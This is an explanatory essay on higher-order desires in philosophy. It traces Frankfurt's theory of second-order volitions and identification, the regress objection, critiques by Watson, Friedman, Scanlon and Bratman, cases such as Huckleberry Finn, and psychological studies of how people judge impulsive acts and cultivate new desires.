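# Higher-order desires and desires about how desires are formed

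## What it means to want a desire

People sometimes have desires about their own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette may wish the craving would go away. A student who has no desire to study statistics may wish she had one, because the job she is after requires it. The smoker's craving is a first-order desire, which is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as smoking or reading. His wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, which is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Higher-order desires are those at the second level or above. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, set out most of this vocabulary to explain what separates persons from other creatures.

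### Desiring, liking and judging good

Explaining what it means to want a desire requires first saying what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. If Janet craves a yellow mango but has none and can't face going to the shop, she still desires a mango, because she would get one if it were less trouble. The condition about belief excludes mere tics. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, but nobody would conclude that she wants to stutter. People can also have desires they aren't currently thinking about. Someone may want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and then.

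A disposition to act is usually accompanied by a feeling and a judgement. A person who desires tea tends to find the thought of tea pleasant and to think that tea would be a good idea. Some philosophers take the pleasure to be the essence of desire, and others the favourable judgement, but there are reasons to distinguish desire from both.

Pleasure, or liking, can occur without wanting, and wanting can occur without liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments that show both. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of the brain never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. With other rats, experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the animals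 met an electrified rod. These rats kept returning to touch the rod, even climbing a barrier to reach it, though the shocks stayed unpleasant. The separation is less dramatic in people. Over ten years, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

These findings concern an urge triggered by cues, which the two psychologists write as "wanting", in quotation marks. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this urge from ordinary desire, the kind someone reports with a sentence beginning "I desire that". The findings from rats therefore show more about craving than about ordinary desires, such as wanting a better job.

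Judging a thing good is harder to separate from desiring it. Many people feel that judging it good to go to a school meeting is enough to get them there. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe went further and held that we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if that person sees it "under the aspect of some good". One difficulty is that rats seem to want to get away from cats but seem to have no notion of the good.

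Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. In his sense, a person can want to do something while feeling nothing about the prospect, while unaware of the desire, or while believing he doesn't have it. He is just as permissive about second-order desires. A person's preferences about his own desires need not be moral judgments, and he may form them on a whim. For example, a smoker can want to lose his craving because cigarettes are expensive, without thinking that smoking is wrong.

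### The physician and the will

Most theories treat the object of a desire as a state of affairs. Nora's desire for tea, for example, is a desire that she drink some tea soon. The object of a second-order desire is a state of affairs involving one's own desires. On the disposition theory, then, to want a desire is to be disposed to do whatever one believes would give one that desire, and to want to lose it is to be disposed to do whatever one believes would remove it.

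Frankfurt divides second-order desires into two kinds, based on his definition of the will. People have many first-order desires at once, and many of these never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean a first-order desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would if he acted. This is different from an intention. If a man firmly intends to stay at his desk but goes out because his desire to go out is stronger, then that desire was his will, despite his intention.

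A physician who treats narcotics addicts with psychotherapy might want to desire the drug himself, because he thinks he could help his patients better if he understood what the desire is like. If he really wants the desire, and not only the sensations that go with craving, he must want some actual inclination to take the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he need not be curious about its effects. He may even make sure beforehand that he can't get the drug if the craving arrives.

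A person can want a desire he doesn't have, so the physician may want to desire the drug without already desiring it. Taking the drug wouldn't give him anything he now wants, because he wants only to have the desire for it. He has a second-order desire, yet he may be perfectly content with his will as it is.

Someone who wants to want to concentrate on his work usually also wants that desire to make him concentrate. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Unlike the physician's wish, a second-order volition presupposes the first-order desire, since a man can't coherently want his desire to concentrate to move him if he has no such desire. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows a possible exception for an admirer who wants to be moved by whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what that desire is. Having the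 first-order desire isn't enough to satisfy the volition. If the man spends the afternoon gossiping, he still wants to concentrate but does not have the will he wants.

Volitions can be mundane. Suppose a drunk is making noise under a man's window. The man wants to yell at him, but he also wants that desire not to move him, because the drunk might throw rocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, classes most second-order desires of this sort as instrumental. Here, the man wants to hold back as a means of protecting his window. He might also want to be civil, in which case staying quiet is an instance of civility rather than a means to it. How often people have a second-order desire purely for its own sake is an open question.

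Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the number of levels of desire, and whether the higher levels have any special authority is a separate dispute.

### Three addicts

For Frankfurt, having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. On his view, non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and adults may act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, and put off acting while he deliberates, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. Even a creature with second-order desires like the physician's would count as a wanton if it had no second-order volitions, though Frankfurt concedes that drawing the line there is somewhat arbitrary.

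His best-known illustration compares addicts whose bodies are in the same condition. Each has an irresistible desire for a drug and always ends up taking it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. At the first level, he wants both to take the drug and to refrain. At the second level, he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. He tries everything he can think of to resist the craving, but fails. Frankfurt concludes that the addict's will is not free, because it is not the will he wants. He also draws the stronger conclusion that, by forming this second-level volition, the addict makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws himself from the other. Identification is this relation to a desire that makes it the person's own rather than a force acting on them. Both desires literally belong to the addict, but he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not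 his, and that he takes it against his will. The phrase "against his will" is odd here, because on Frankfurt's account the craving is the addict's will. Frankfurt grants that such statements are puzzling.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, perhaps through conditioning, but he has no second-order volition. He may think hard about where to find the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Whichever desire is stronger, the other goes unsatisfied, and he has no stake in which one it is. Calling him neutral would be misleading, because that suggests he regards the two desires as equally acceptable. He too lacks freedom of the will, but "by default", as Frankfurt puts it, because there is no will he wants and so nothing for his actual will to match or fall short of.

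Frankfurt's willing addict wants the drug and is delighted to want it. His second-order volition is that the craving move him to act, and if it began to fade he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt says the man's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt also holds that the man takes the drug freely and of his own free will. His desire for it is effective both because he is addicted and because he wants it to be effective. By wanting this, he has made the will his own, and he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

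On this account, having a free will is different from acting of one's own free will. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a page of teaching notes, says that a person's will is free if and only if their effective desires are at least partly a function of their second-order volitions. The word "partly" makes this definition a little too broad. The willing addict's volition is one of the two things that make his craving effective, so on a loose reading he would count as having a free will. A safer test is whether a different volition would have given him a different will. He fails this test because his will would have been the same.

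None of these men has a free will, but Frankfurt thinks a person can have volitions without a struggle. Some people, for example, want to be kind and are kind without forethought or effort.

The example also assumes that the craving is irresistible. Robinson and Berridge write that most researchers think people with addictions can resist at times, and can adjust their drug use for a while in response to incentives or threats. They still call some addiction compulsive, meaning that a person may resist an unusually intense urge many times and eventually give in. A real unwilling addict would sometimes resist. The comparison between the addicts still holds because it depends on what each man wants his will to be, but it is a poor guide to clinical addiction.

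### One desire, three questions

A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her to act or accepting how it was formed. Lena, for example, wants to go running in the mornings. She wants to have this desire and would be sorry to lose it. But she doesn't want it to move her to run this month, because she has hurt her knee and her doctor has told her to rest. Suppose she also traces the desire to a year of remarks about her weight from an older sister, and resents that it was formed this way.

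The answers can change separately. When the knee heals, the second becomes yes and the others stay the same. If Lena finds that she had misremembered, and was happily running with her father years before her sister said anything, the third changes, though the desire is no stronger than before and has the same object. If she has promised to run a race for charity, she could also come to wish that she had no desire to run, but still want the desire to get her out of bed until the race is over.

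Frankfurt's definitions cover the first two questions. Whether Lena wants to have the desire concerns her second-order desires, and whether she wants it to move her concerns her second-order volitions. The definitions don't cover the third question, because neither refers to the history of the first-order desire or of the attitude towards it. Frankfurt seems to have left this out deliberately, since he places no essential restriction on the basis on which people form their volitions. When he imagines that another person has deliberately made the willing addict an addict, he says only that both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

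Frankfurt comes closest to the matter when he remarks that people can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that their will matches their volitions by luck and not by their own doing. Lecture notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether it matters if upbringing produced the match. That question is about how the two levels came to agree, whereas Lena's complaint is about where the lower one came from. In *Free Will*, an anthology that includes Frankfurt's paper, Watson (1982) noted a related gap, which is that Frankfurt's distinctions help with compulsive desires but fail to deal with the origins of second-order attitudes.

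When Lena minds how she came by her desire, she has a process desire, which is a desire about how one's desires form or change, whatever their content. She could object to her sister's remarks just as much if they had left her wanting to play the piano. Philosophers also speak of endorsement, which is approving, on reflection, of having a desire or of the process that formed it. Lena endorses having the desire but not the process. There are competing theories about which processes deserve endorsement.

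A process desire about the past does not fit easily with the disposition theory, because nothing Lena does can change what her sister said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with the desire never to have been born, and one reply is to call such attitudes wishes rather than desires proper. Lena's process desire about the future does not have this problem. She wants no more of her desires to come from that source, so she leaves the room when her sister starts talking about weight.

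## Whether a higher-order desire speaks for the person

Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict's second-order volition settles which of his conflicting desires is truly his. Philosophers often say that the volition "speaks for" the addict, meaning that it shows where he stands in the conflict. But the volition is also a desire, and Frankfurt allows that a person may form such a volition on a whim. It is unclear why a volition formed that way should show where the addict stands if his craving doesn't.

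### The regress

Suppose Omar has heard a damaging story about a colleague and wants to repeat it at lunch, but he also wants this desire not to move him. Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition. On his account, it makes the desire to keep quiet Omar's own and turns the desire to gossip into something like an outside force. But Omar also thinks his scruple is primness he picked up from his mother, and he wants it to stop governing what he does. This third-order desire opposes his second-order volition. If a desire is Omar's own because he wants it from one level up, his scruple now seems as foreign to him as his desire to gossip.

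The general argument has four steps:

1. A first-order desire is a person's own only if she has a second-order desire in its favour.
2. That second-order desire can make the first-order desire hers only if it is hers already.
3. A second-order desire becomes hers in the same way, through a desire one level further up.
4. She therefore needs a third-order desire, and by the same reasoning a fourth-order one, without end.

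Nobody has an endless series of desires, so the series has to stop at a desire that no higher one supports. If that top desire isn't the person's own, then all the desires that are her own rest on one that isn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the ab initio problem, from the Latin for "from the beginning". If the top desire is hers for some reason other than support from above, the theory is incomplete until it states that reason.

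One could deny the second step. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a defence of the layered view, notes that self-government may have to develop from something that isn't self-governed. That seems right as a point about development, since every reflective adult was once an infant with no second-order desires. But it doesn't save Frankfurt's account, because if some desires can belong to a person without the support of a higher-order desire, we need to know why Omar's desire to gossip can't be one of them.

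Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep someone from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed another at the next level. He thought that someone who kept doing this would be on the way to destroying himself as a person. He also granted that second-order desires can conflict, so moving up a level doesn't guarantee relief from inner division. If the conflict is bad enough, it either paralyses the person or leaves his first-order desires to determine what he does without his participation.

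### Watson's objection

Watson's objection in *Free Agency* (1975) is simpler and applies before anyone appeals to third-order desires. He saw no reason why someone couldn't be a wanton about his second-order desires, having several and not caring which prevails. Since second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, adding them to a conflict only serves "to increase the number of contenders". If the addict's desire to abstain and his second-order desire that it prevail together overcome his craving, this shows that their combined strength was greater, but not that he sides with them.

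Watson also thought Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they prefer, and the answer may be something they had no desire to do until then. A woman who concludes that she should visit her uncle in hospital will also want her desire to visit him to win out over her desire to stay at home. This second-order volition follows from her judgement about the visit and gets its standing from that judgement. If commitment to a course of action is what matters, people can have it without first forming higher-order desires.

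Instead of levels of desire, Watson proposed two sources of motivation, an idea he took from Plato. He contrasted Plato's view with that of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, using the standard model of rational choice. In that model, a person assigns an initial value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Hume thought reason only does this calculation, whereas Plato thought it sets the initial values. On Plato's view, thinking an outcome good already involves some desire for it, but a person can also desire an outcome without thinking it good.

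Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Each wants to do something they see no value in at all, rather than something whose small value is outweighed by other considerations. Watson thought a lasting desire could also be like this. A man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work sees nothing to be said for acting on them. He differs from a celibate who values sex but values abstinence more, because the celibate thinks he is giving something up.

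Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that produce her all-things-considered judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the considerations that actually move her. The two overlap heavily, because a supposed value that never moved her at all wouldn't be her value. She acts freely to the extent that her values determine what she does. A kleptomaniac doesn't steal freely, because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement about stealing.

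This gives Watson an answer to the regress. A person can reject one of her values only by appealing to others that she still holds. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view left from which to reject anything, so the demand for further support does not end arbitrarily.

But the argument shows only that a person must have some values to have a standpoint. It doesn't show that any particular value of hers is part of that standpoint, and some apparent values may not be. Watson himself describes people whose aversion to divorce comes purely from their upbringing, and who still feel it when they no longer see any reason to stay married. He doesn't count the aversion as one of their values, even though they may express it by calling divorce wicked. He says a person's real values are the ends and principles she would articulate, in a cool and undeceived moment, as defining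 a good life. He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" to suppose that most people have such an articulate conception.

Another problem is that people can stand behind things they don't judge best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes Frankfurt's case of a mother who puts her need for her relationship with her child above what she has judged best. She may be glad to do so. Frankfurt says that if he somehow concluded his children's well-being wasn't worth seeking, he would probably go on loving them, and wouldn't feel the love had become alien to him. Watson came to agree that his own account had this weakness. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he allowed that someone can throw himself into an activity he doesn't think best without feeling at odds with himself.

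### Frankfurt's three replies

Frankfurt kept revising his account of identification for decades. In judging the revisions, it helps to ask both whether the series of desires ends and whether anything explains why its last member has authority over the others. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* separates these questions and notes that some critics think Frankfurt answered the first but left the second open.

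Frankfurt's reply in 1971 appealed to decisive commitment. He imagines a person who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to have this second-order desire, the person can properly say that the question doesn't arise. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt thought it made little difference whether we say that the commitment implicitly creates endless confirming desires or that it makes questions about them pointless.

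Watson called this answer lame. If "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment has some authority of its own, then the commitment makes the desire his, and a commitment is different from a second-order desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, similarly finds the reply makeshift and complains that Frankfurt never explains what entitles the higher desire to overrule the lower one. Omar could make his scruple "decisive" by refusing to think about his mother, and the 1971 account makes it hard to say how that would differ from real commitment.

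In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt tried to remove the arbitrariness. He now said that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone can always add a column of figures again, but if he is confident that another check would give the same total, he has a good reason to stop. He might still be wrong, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but anyone who deliberates runs that risk. A person who commits himself in this way is also trying to overcome a division within himself, and he constrains his later choices.

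I think the comparison does end the series without arbitrariness. But confidence in a sum has authority because the right total doesn't depend on the person adding. If there are likewise good and bad reasons for wanting to concentrate on one's work, the commitment can get its authority from them, which brings Frankfurt's view close to Watson's. Otherwise, the person's confidence is only another fact about his psychology.

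Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, reaches a similar point with a different argument. Frankfurt's 1987 paper distinguishes two ways of resolving a conflict between desires. A man who wants both to see a film and to hear a concert can rank the two desires, and the one that loses is still fully his. A person may instead expel a desire as an "outlaw". Scanlon asks what a desire must be like for someone to outlaw it. He imagines a teacher whose hated rival has a daughter at the school. The teacher wants to keep the girl out of the leading role in the school play because he can't stand the thought of pleasing her father. He judges that this is no reason to deny her the part, yet it keeps striking him as one. The teacher has something to overrule in this case, because his desire involves a claim about what counts as a reason and he has rejected that claim.

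In his later essays, Frankfurt instead describes the passions as having only brute force and making no claims on anyone. But a person can only resist a brute force, not overrule it. And if second-order volitions have authority while first-order desires have none, then they are different kinds of state, even though Frankfurt calls both of them desires. That difference in kind, rather than the difference in level, would then explain the authority of second-order volitions.

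In the 1990s, Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with having it. Being satisfied means having no wish to change how things stand in his mind. It is an absence of "restlessness or resistance", in the phrase quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is Frankfurt's neatest answer to the regress, because satisfaction isn't a further desire or decision that the person would have to identify with in turn. Omar isn't satisfied with his scruple, because he would like to be rid of it. If he lost interest in changing it, the scruple would be his without a fourth-order desire to make it so.

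Satisfaction introduces no further source of authority, but it may be too weak to give a desire any authority. A depressed or exhausted man may stop resisting a desire because he has no energy to resist anything. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the absence of resistance come from the person's understanding of his own condition, without his deliberately producing it. This restriction is sensible, but it gives reflection a role again. A man who understands his condition and feels no urge to change it may have accepted it or given up on it, and the missing urge alone doesn't seem enough to show which. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, doubts that Frankfurt solved the problem, even with these additions.

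Other critics object to the ideal of inner unity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is inescapable for many people of mixed race, who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. It would be strange to conclude that neither tradition belongs to them. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to well-being, and so deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal.

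Scanlon draws a distinction that makes these objections easier to assess. He separates the question of whether a desire belongs to someone in a way that opens him to praise or criticism from the question of whether, from his own point of view, it is fully his and part of who he is. Rereading Frankfurt's articles, Scanlon noticed that their emphasis had moved over twenty-five years from responsibility towards psychic health. Being at peace with one's desires may well be healthy, but it doesn't follow that a person held to account for a desire can disown it because he isn't at peace with it.

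### Policies that last

The American philosopher Michael Bratman tried to keep the layered structure and explain its authority by what it does over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the fact that people make plans, which connect what they do now with what they decided months earlier. Some plans are general, such as a policy of never drinking before driving. Bratman thinks people also have policies about their desires, in particular about which desires to treat as reasons when they deliberate.

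Suppose Nadia often feels vindictive towards her former husband. She can't prevent the feeling, but she has a policy of giving it no weight when she makes decisions about their children. If the school asks which parent should come to a meeting, she doesn't treat the fact that he would hate to miss it as a reason to go in his place. Her policy is a higher-order attitude because it concerns the role of one of her desires. But it is an intention, not merely another desire. It commits her in advance and gives her a reason to treat next month's decision like this month's.

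Bratman then has to explain why the policy speaks for Nadia. He draws on an idea associated with the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, that a person's identity over time consists largely in psychological connections, such as the one between an intention and the later act that carries it out. Policies like Nadia's create and maintain such connections, which helps to make her one agent over the years. Bratman takes this to be the source of their authority. He also adds a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction, requiring that a person's policy not conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

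This does end the regress. Nadia doesn't need a policy about her policy, because its authority comes from its role rather than from approval. It also answers Watson's complaint about contenders, since a policy that settles how much weight each contender gets isn't just another contender. And it explains why a passing whim about a craving carries so little weight, which Frankfurt's definitions never explained.

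Bratman openly brings in a new source of authority, but organising a life may not be enough to give a policy that authority. A man whose parents taught him to despise his own ambitions might have a settled policy of ignoring them, and the policy might hold his life together for forty years. Its organising role doesn't distinguish him from someone whose modesty is his own. His other policies won't conflict with it either if they have grown up around it.

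### When the lower desire has the better claim

The man with suppressed ambitions resembles a woman in one of Marilyn Friedman's cases in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986). The woman grew up believing that a woman's place is in the home. According to her highest principles, she should be content there, and she disapproves of her own wish for something else. But she is frustrated and miserable. On a simple layered view, her principles speak for her and her discontent does not. Friedman thought the reverse could easily be true, because the woman's principles may be a product of her upbringing, while her frustration may be her best guide to what she wants from her life.

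Friedman rejected the assumption that a person's highest-order desires express a true self, free of the influences that formed her other desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she regarded this assumption as begging the question. She proposed that a person governs herself to the extent that her desires of different orders are integrated with one another. In integrating them, a person can correct a desire in light of a principle or a principle in light of a desire.

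Frankfurt's later account, on which identification requires satisfaction, can explain part of this. The frustrated woman is plainly restless, so she isn't satisfied with her devotion to the home, and her principles therefore don't speak for her. But she also disapproves of her discontent, so she isn't satisfied with that either. On this account she is divided, and neither side speaks for her. Friedman makes the stronger claim that the woman's discontent can be a reason to revise her principles even before she has endorsed that discontent.

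A better-known case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning South, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's society has taught him to believe that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is stealing. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds he can't do it and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

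Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used the case in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, and their usual examples are people who eat the cake or skip the exercise. Huck's is an inverse case because he acts against his judgement and does the right thing. Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves praise for it. His act comes from his regard for Jim as a friend and a fellow human being, which has grown during the journey and shapes much of what he notices and feels. They propose that people deserve more credit or blame for an act when the attitudes behind it are more deeply integrated into their whole personality, whether those attitudes are principles or first-order desires. On this view, an addict's craving may count for little because it fits so badly with everything else he cares about, not because he disapproves of it.

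Scanlon gives the example of a man who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but who never thinks of them when he makes plans with other people. Because he knows this, he goes back each time and considers what she would prefer. She might appreciate the effort and still regret that he has to make it. It would be odd to tell her that his thoughtlessness isn't really his because he has judged against it. Scanlon concludes that people's spontaneous reactions belong to them, as do their reflective judgements, and that these reactions can matter a great deal in friendship and love.

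One reply from defenders of the layered view is that Huck may have the second-order volition he seems to lack. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, thinks about their journey, and tears the letter up, saying that he will go to hell. He still believes that helping Jim is wicked, but he has chosen which desire to act on. Frankfurt never required a volition to agree with a person's moral beliefs, so Huck's resolve can count as one. This reply works quite well for the letter but less well for the earlier scene on the river, where Huck makes no such choice and simply can't go through with his plan.

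Watson's account allows a different reply. What Huck calls his conscience may come only from his upbringing, like the lingering aversion to divorce, and so may not be among his values. But Huck would probably defend it in a cool moment. He has never heard a serious argument against slavery, and he thinks less of himself for failing to act on what he was taught.

Defenders can also concede that Huck deserves praise but deny that he governs himself, since Scanlon distinguishes these two questions. Huck's kindness may be to his credit even if, on the river, he experiences it as something that happened to him. I find this the strongest of the replies, but it concedes a good deal, because responsibility no longer depends on second-order volitions. Frankfurt had used them to explain why the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

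Frankfurt's later work moves somewhat closer to his critics' view. Scanlon discusses Frankfurt's example of Lord Fawn, a character in Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn decides to question an estate steward about the behaviour of the woman he is engaged to. Once the conversation starts, "every feeling of his nature" revolts at discussing such a thing with such a man, and he can't continue. Frankfurt says that this revolt expresses Fawn's will rather than opposing it, and that his decision to ask the questions had failed to reflect his will. Frankfurt calls this kind of inability volitional necessity and traces it to what a person cares about.

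*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* uses this idea to defend hierarchy. A person can identify with a desire by deciding to, but such decisions are effective only if they rest on things he already cares about. Caring doesn't depend on deciding in the same way. The view remains layered, because the person must be able to become aware of what he cares about and endorse it, but the endorsement comes last. If that is right, Huck already cares about Jim on the river, and he endorses that caring only later, in his resolve over the letter. The drawback is that a higher-order desire no longer has authority simply by being higher, since it has to match something that was there before it.

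### What observers assume

Readers approve of Huck's friendship and disapprove of his principles, so they may be treating whichever they approve of as the real Huck. If he had been raised on kind principles and had helped the slave-catchers out of spite, they might not say that the lower desire was the real Huck. Moral approval may be influencing the whole debate in the same way.

Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (*Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, 2003) studied how people use assumptions about second-order desires, or "metadesires", when they judge someone who acts on impulse. In their first experiment, 189 Yale undergraduates each read three short stories. Some read about good acts, such as paying an elderly woman's $50 grocery bill, and others about bad ones, such as walking out on a $50 restaurant bill. The person in the story acted either deliberately or on an overwhelming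 urge. The students rated the act and the person on nine-point scales from extreme blame to extreme praise. The psychologists scored each rating by its distance from the neutral midpoint, so the maximum score for either blame or praise was 4.

Students reacted more strongly to bad acts (an average of 2.5) than to good ones (1.5). More importantly, they blamed people less for a bad act if it was impulsive, but praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones. If lack of control were all that mattered, praise should have fallen as well.

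Pizarro and colleagues suspected that the students were inferring a second-order desire. A man who smashes a car window in a rage presumably wishes he didn't have such rages, while a man who gives away his coat out of overwhelming sympathy is presumably glad of his sympathy. In the second experiment, 47 students read twelve new stories, and in a third of them the person acted on an impulse he would rather not have had. The asymmetry between impulsive and deliberate acts appeared again. But when the person rejected his own impulse, the students gave less praise for good acts as well as less blame for bad ones, and the remaining praise was weaker than the remaining blame.

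The students might have read the rejected impulse as later regret, so the third experiment left out how the person felt about his impulse. Instead, 37 students judged eight stories and rated, from 1 to 9, how much each person wanted to have the impulse he acted on. The average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. The asymmetry in blame and praise was clear at first but no longer significant once the psychologists controlled for these ratings.

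So observers seem to take account of what they think a person wants to want, and they tend to assume that it is something good. But the scale's midpoint was 5, so an average of 4.8 means that students were close to neutral about whether the angry man wanted his anger, rather than confident that he rejected it. One of the three questions behind the rating asked how far the person "really" wanted to do what he did, which isn't a question about a second-order desire. The statistical test also can't show which judgement came first. A student who had already decided to go easy on the window-smasher might then have inferred that he didn't want his anger. The second experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because the psychologists varied the second-order desire themselves.

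Even so, the results of Pizarro and colleagues' second experiment have two possible explanations. Students may have thought that the second-order desire spoke for the person, so that the man who rejected his sympathy hadn't really done a kind thing. Or they may have judged each desire separately and added up the results, counting a wish to be less sympathetic against someone and a wish to be less angry in their favor. On the second explanation, which fits Scanlon's view, desires at both levels belong to the person and neither level has authority over the other. Experiments on the "true self" test more directly whether observers assign people the desires that the observers themselves approve of.

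Even a cleaner result wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute, because it would show only how students assign credit. Friedman, like Arpaly and Schroeder, claims that a common way of assigning it can be mistaken. The stories also leave out why the person rejects his impulse, which matters in Huck's case. A man may wish he were less generous because he can't pay his rent, because he despises the people he helps, or because, like Huck, he has learned to call his generosity a sin.

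## How wanting a desire can produce or weaken it

A second-order desire can change what a person wants, whether or not it represents her own standpoint. Watson objected that such a desire only adds another competitor to the conflict, but that addition can still affect which desire wins. Understood causally, the hierarchical view is that people sometimes gain or lose first-order desires because they want to.

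A second-order desire can change which first-order desire a person acts on, or it can change the first-order desires themselves. A smoker who wants to lose his craving might walk past the tobacconist every day for a year without buying cigarettes, but his craving has weakened only if he now wants them less. Even then, his second-order desire may not be the cause. A heart attack might have frightened him so badly that the fear both ended the craving and made him want to be rid of it. His second-order desire contributed only if the craving would have lasted longer without it.

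On the disposition theory, a second-order desire affects other desires mostly by leading the person to act, so its influence depends on the person's beliefs about how desires change. Someone with false beliefs about this can want very much to change and still fail. Some desires also barely change whatever method is used, as attempts to change sexual orientation suggest.

### Learning to love the string quartet

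Ruth wants to love classical music. String quartets bore her, but her husband plays the viola, and she can tell that he gets something out of them that she doesn't. Like Frankfurt's physician, she wants a desire she lacks, but unlike him, she hopes it will move her to act.

At its simplest, Ruth's second-order desire can give her a motive at the moment of choice. One evening she can put on a Brahms quartet or watch another episode of a crime series. The quartet doesn't appeal to her, but she thinks that listening might help her come to love such music, so she puts it on. Added motives can be powerful. According to *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge 2014), airline pilots and anaesthesiologists with a known addiction are remarkably good at giving up when they must pass frequent random drug tests or lose their jobs. Their motive comes from outside, though, and their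 success shows that they stopped taking drugs, not that they stopped craving them. Ruth's motive can likewise get her to the end of the quartet without making her like it any better.

Her attention while listening may have more effect. She will mostly notice her boredom if she keeps checking how many minutes are left, but she has a chance of enjoying something if she follows the cello or waits for the opening tune to come back. People can also redescribe their options to themselves. In a 2022 forum thread, *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?*, Lukas Gloor imagines choosing between a weekend of skiing and a weekend at home. If he leans towards skiing, he starts to see "warm and cozy" as lazy, and being cold and tired as a chance to build resilience. Gloor points out that this ability helps people stick to their values under temptation, but also helps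 them rationalise.

Ruth can also change the situations she is in. In a concert hall there is no television, and the people around her are enjoying the music. In February, when she feels keen, she buys a non-refundable ticket for eight Thursday concerts. By November she is tired and would rather stay in, but she has spent the money and her husband is waiting by the door. *Desire and Desire Regulation* (Hofmann, Kotabe and colleagues, 2015) describes psychologists' growing interest in such preventive strategies, which people use to prepare for later self-control.

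After enough Thursdays, Ruth may form a habit. She starts putting on a quartet while she cooks on Sundays, without having to decide to. A habit isn't yet a desire, since she might do this every week and hardly hear the music. But if the speaker breaks and she misses the music itself, she has acquired a first-order desire for it because she wanted to have that desire.

In practice, people mix these methods. *Self-control in daily life*, a study of how people handle temptation, found that different strategies were about equally effective and that using several at once worked especially well.

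### Pursuing a value one doesn't yet hold

Unlike the physician, Ruth only half knows what she is after. The American philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a similar case in *Aspiration* (2018), in which a student takes a music-appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. It is hard to say what her reason is. If she already valued the music properly, she wouldn't need the class. If she is there for something else she values, such as a good grade, she has no reason to keep listening once she has it.

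Callard answers that the student acts on a proleptic reason, meaning that she acts in anticipation of a value she can't yet fully appreciate. She suspects that the music has something worth hearing, and she knows that her grasp of it is poor. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value he already understands, such as money or fame. Someone who only wanted to seem cultivated could learn a few opinions about Brahms and stop there, but Ruth would feel that she had missed the point if she did the same.

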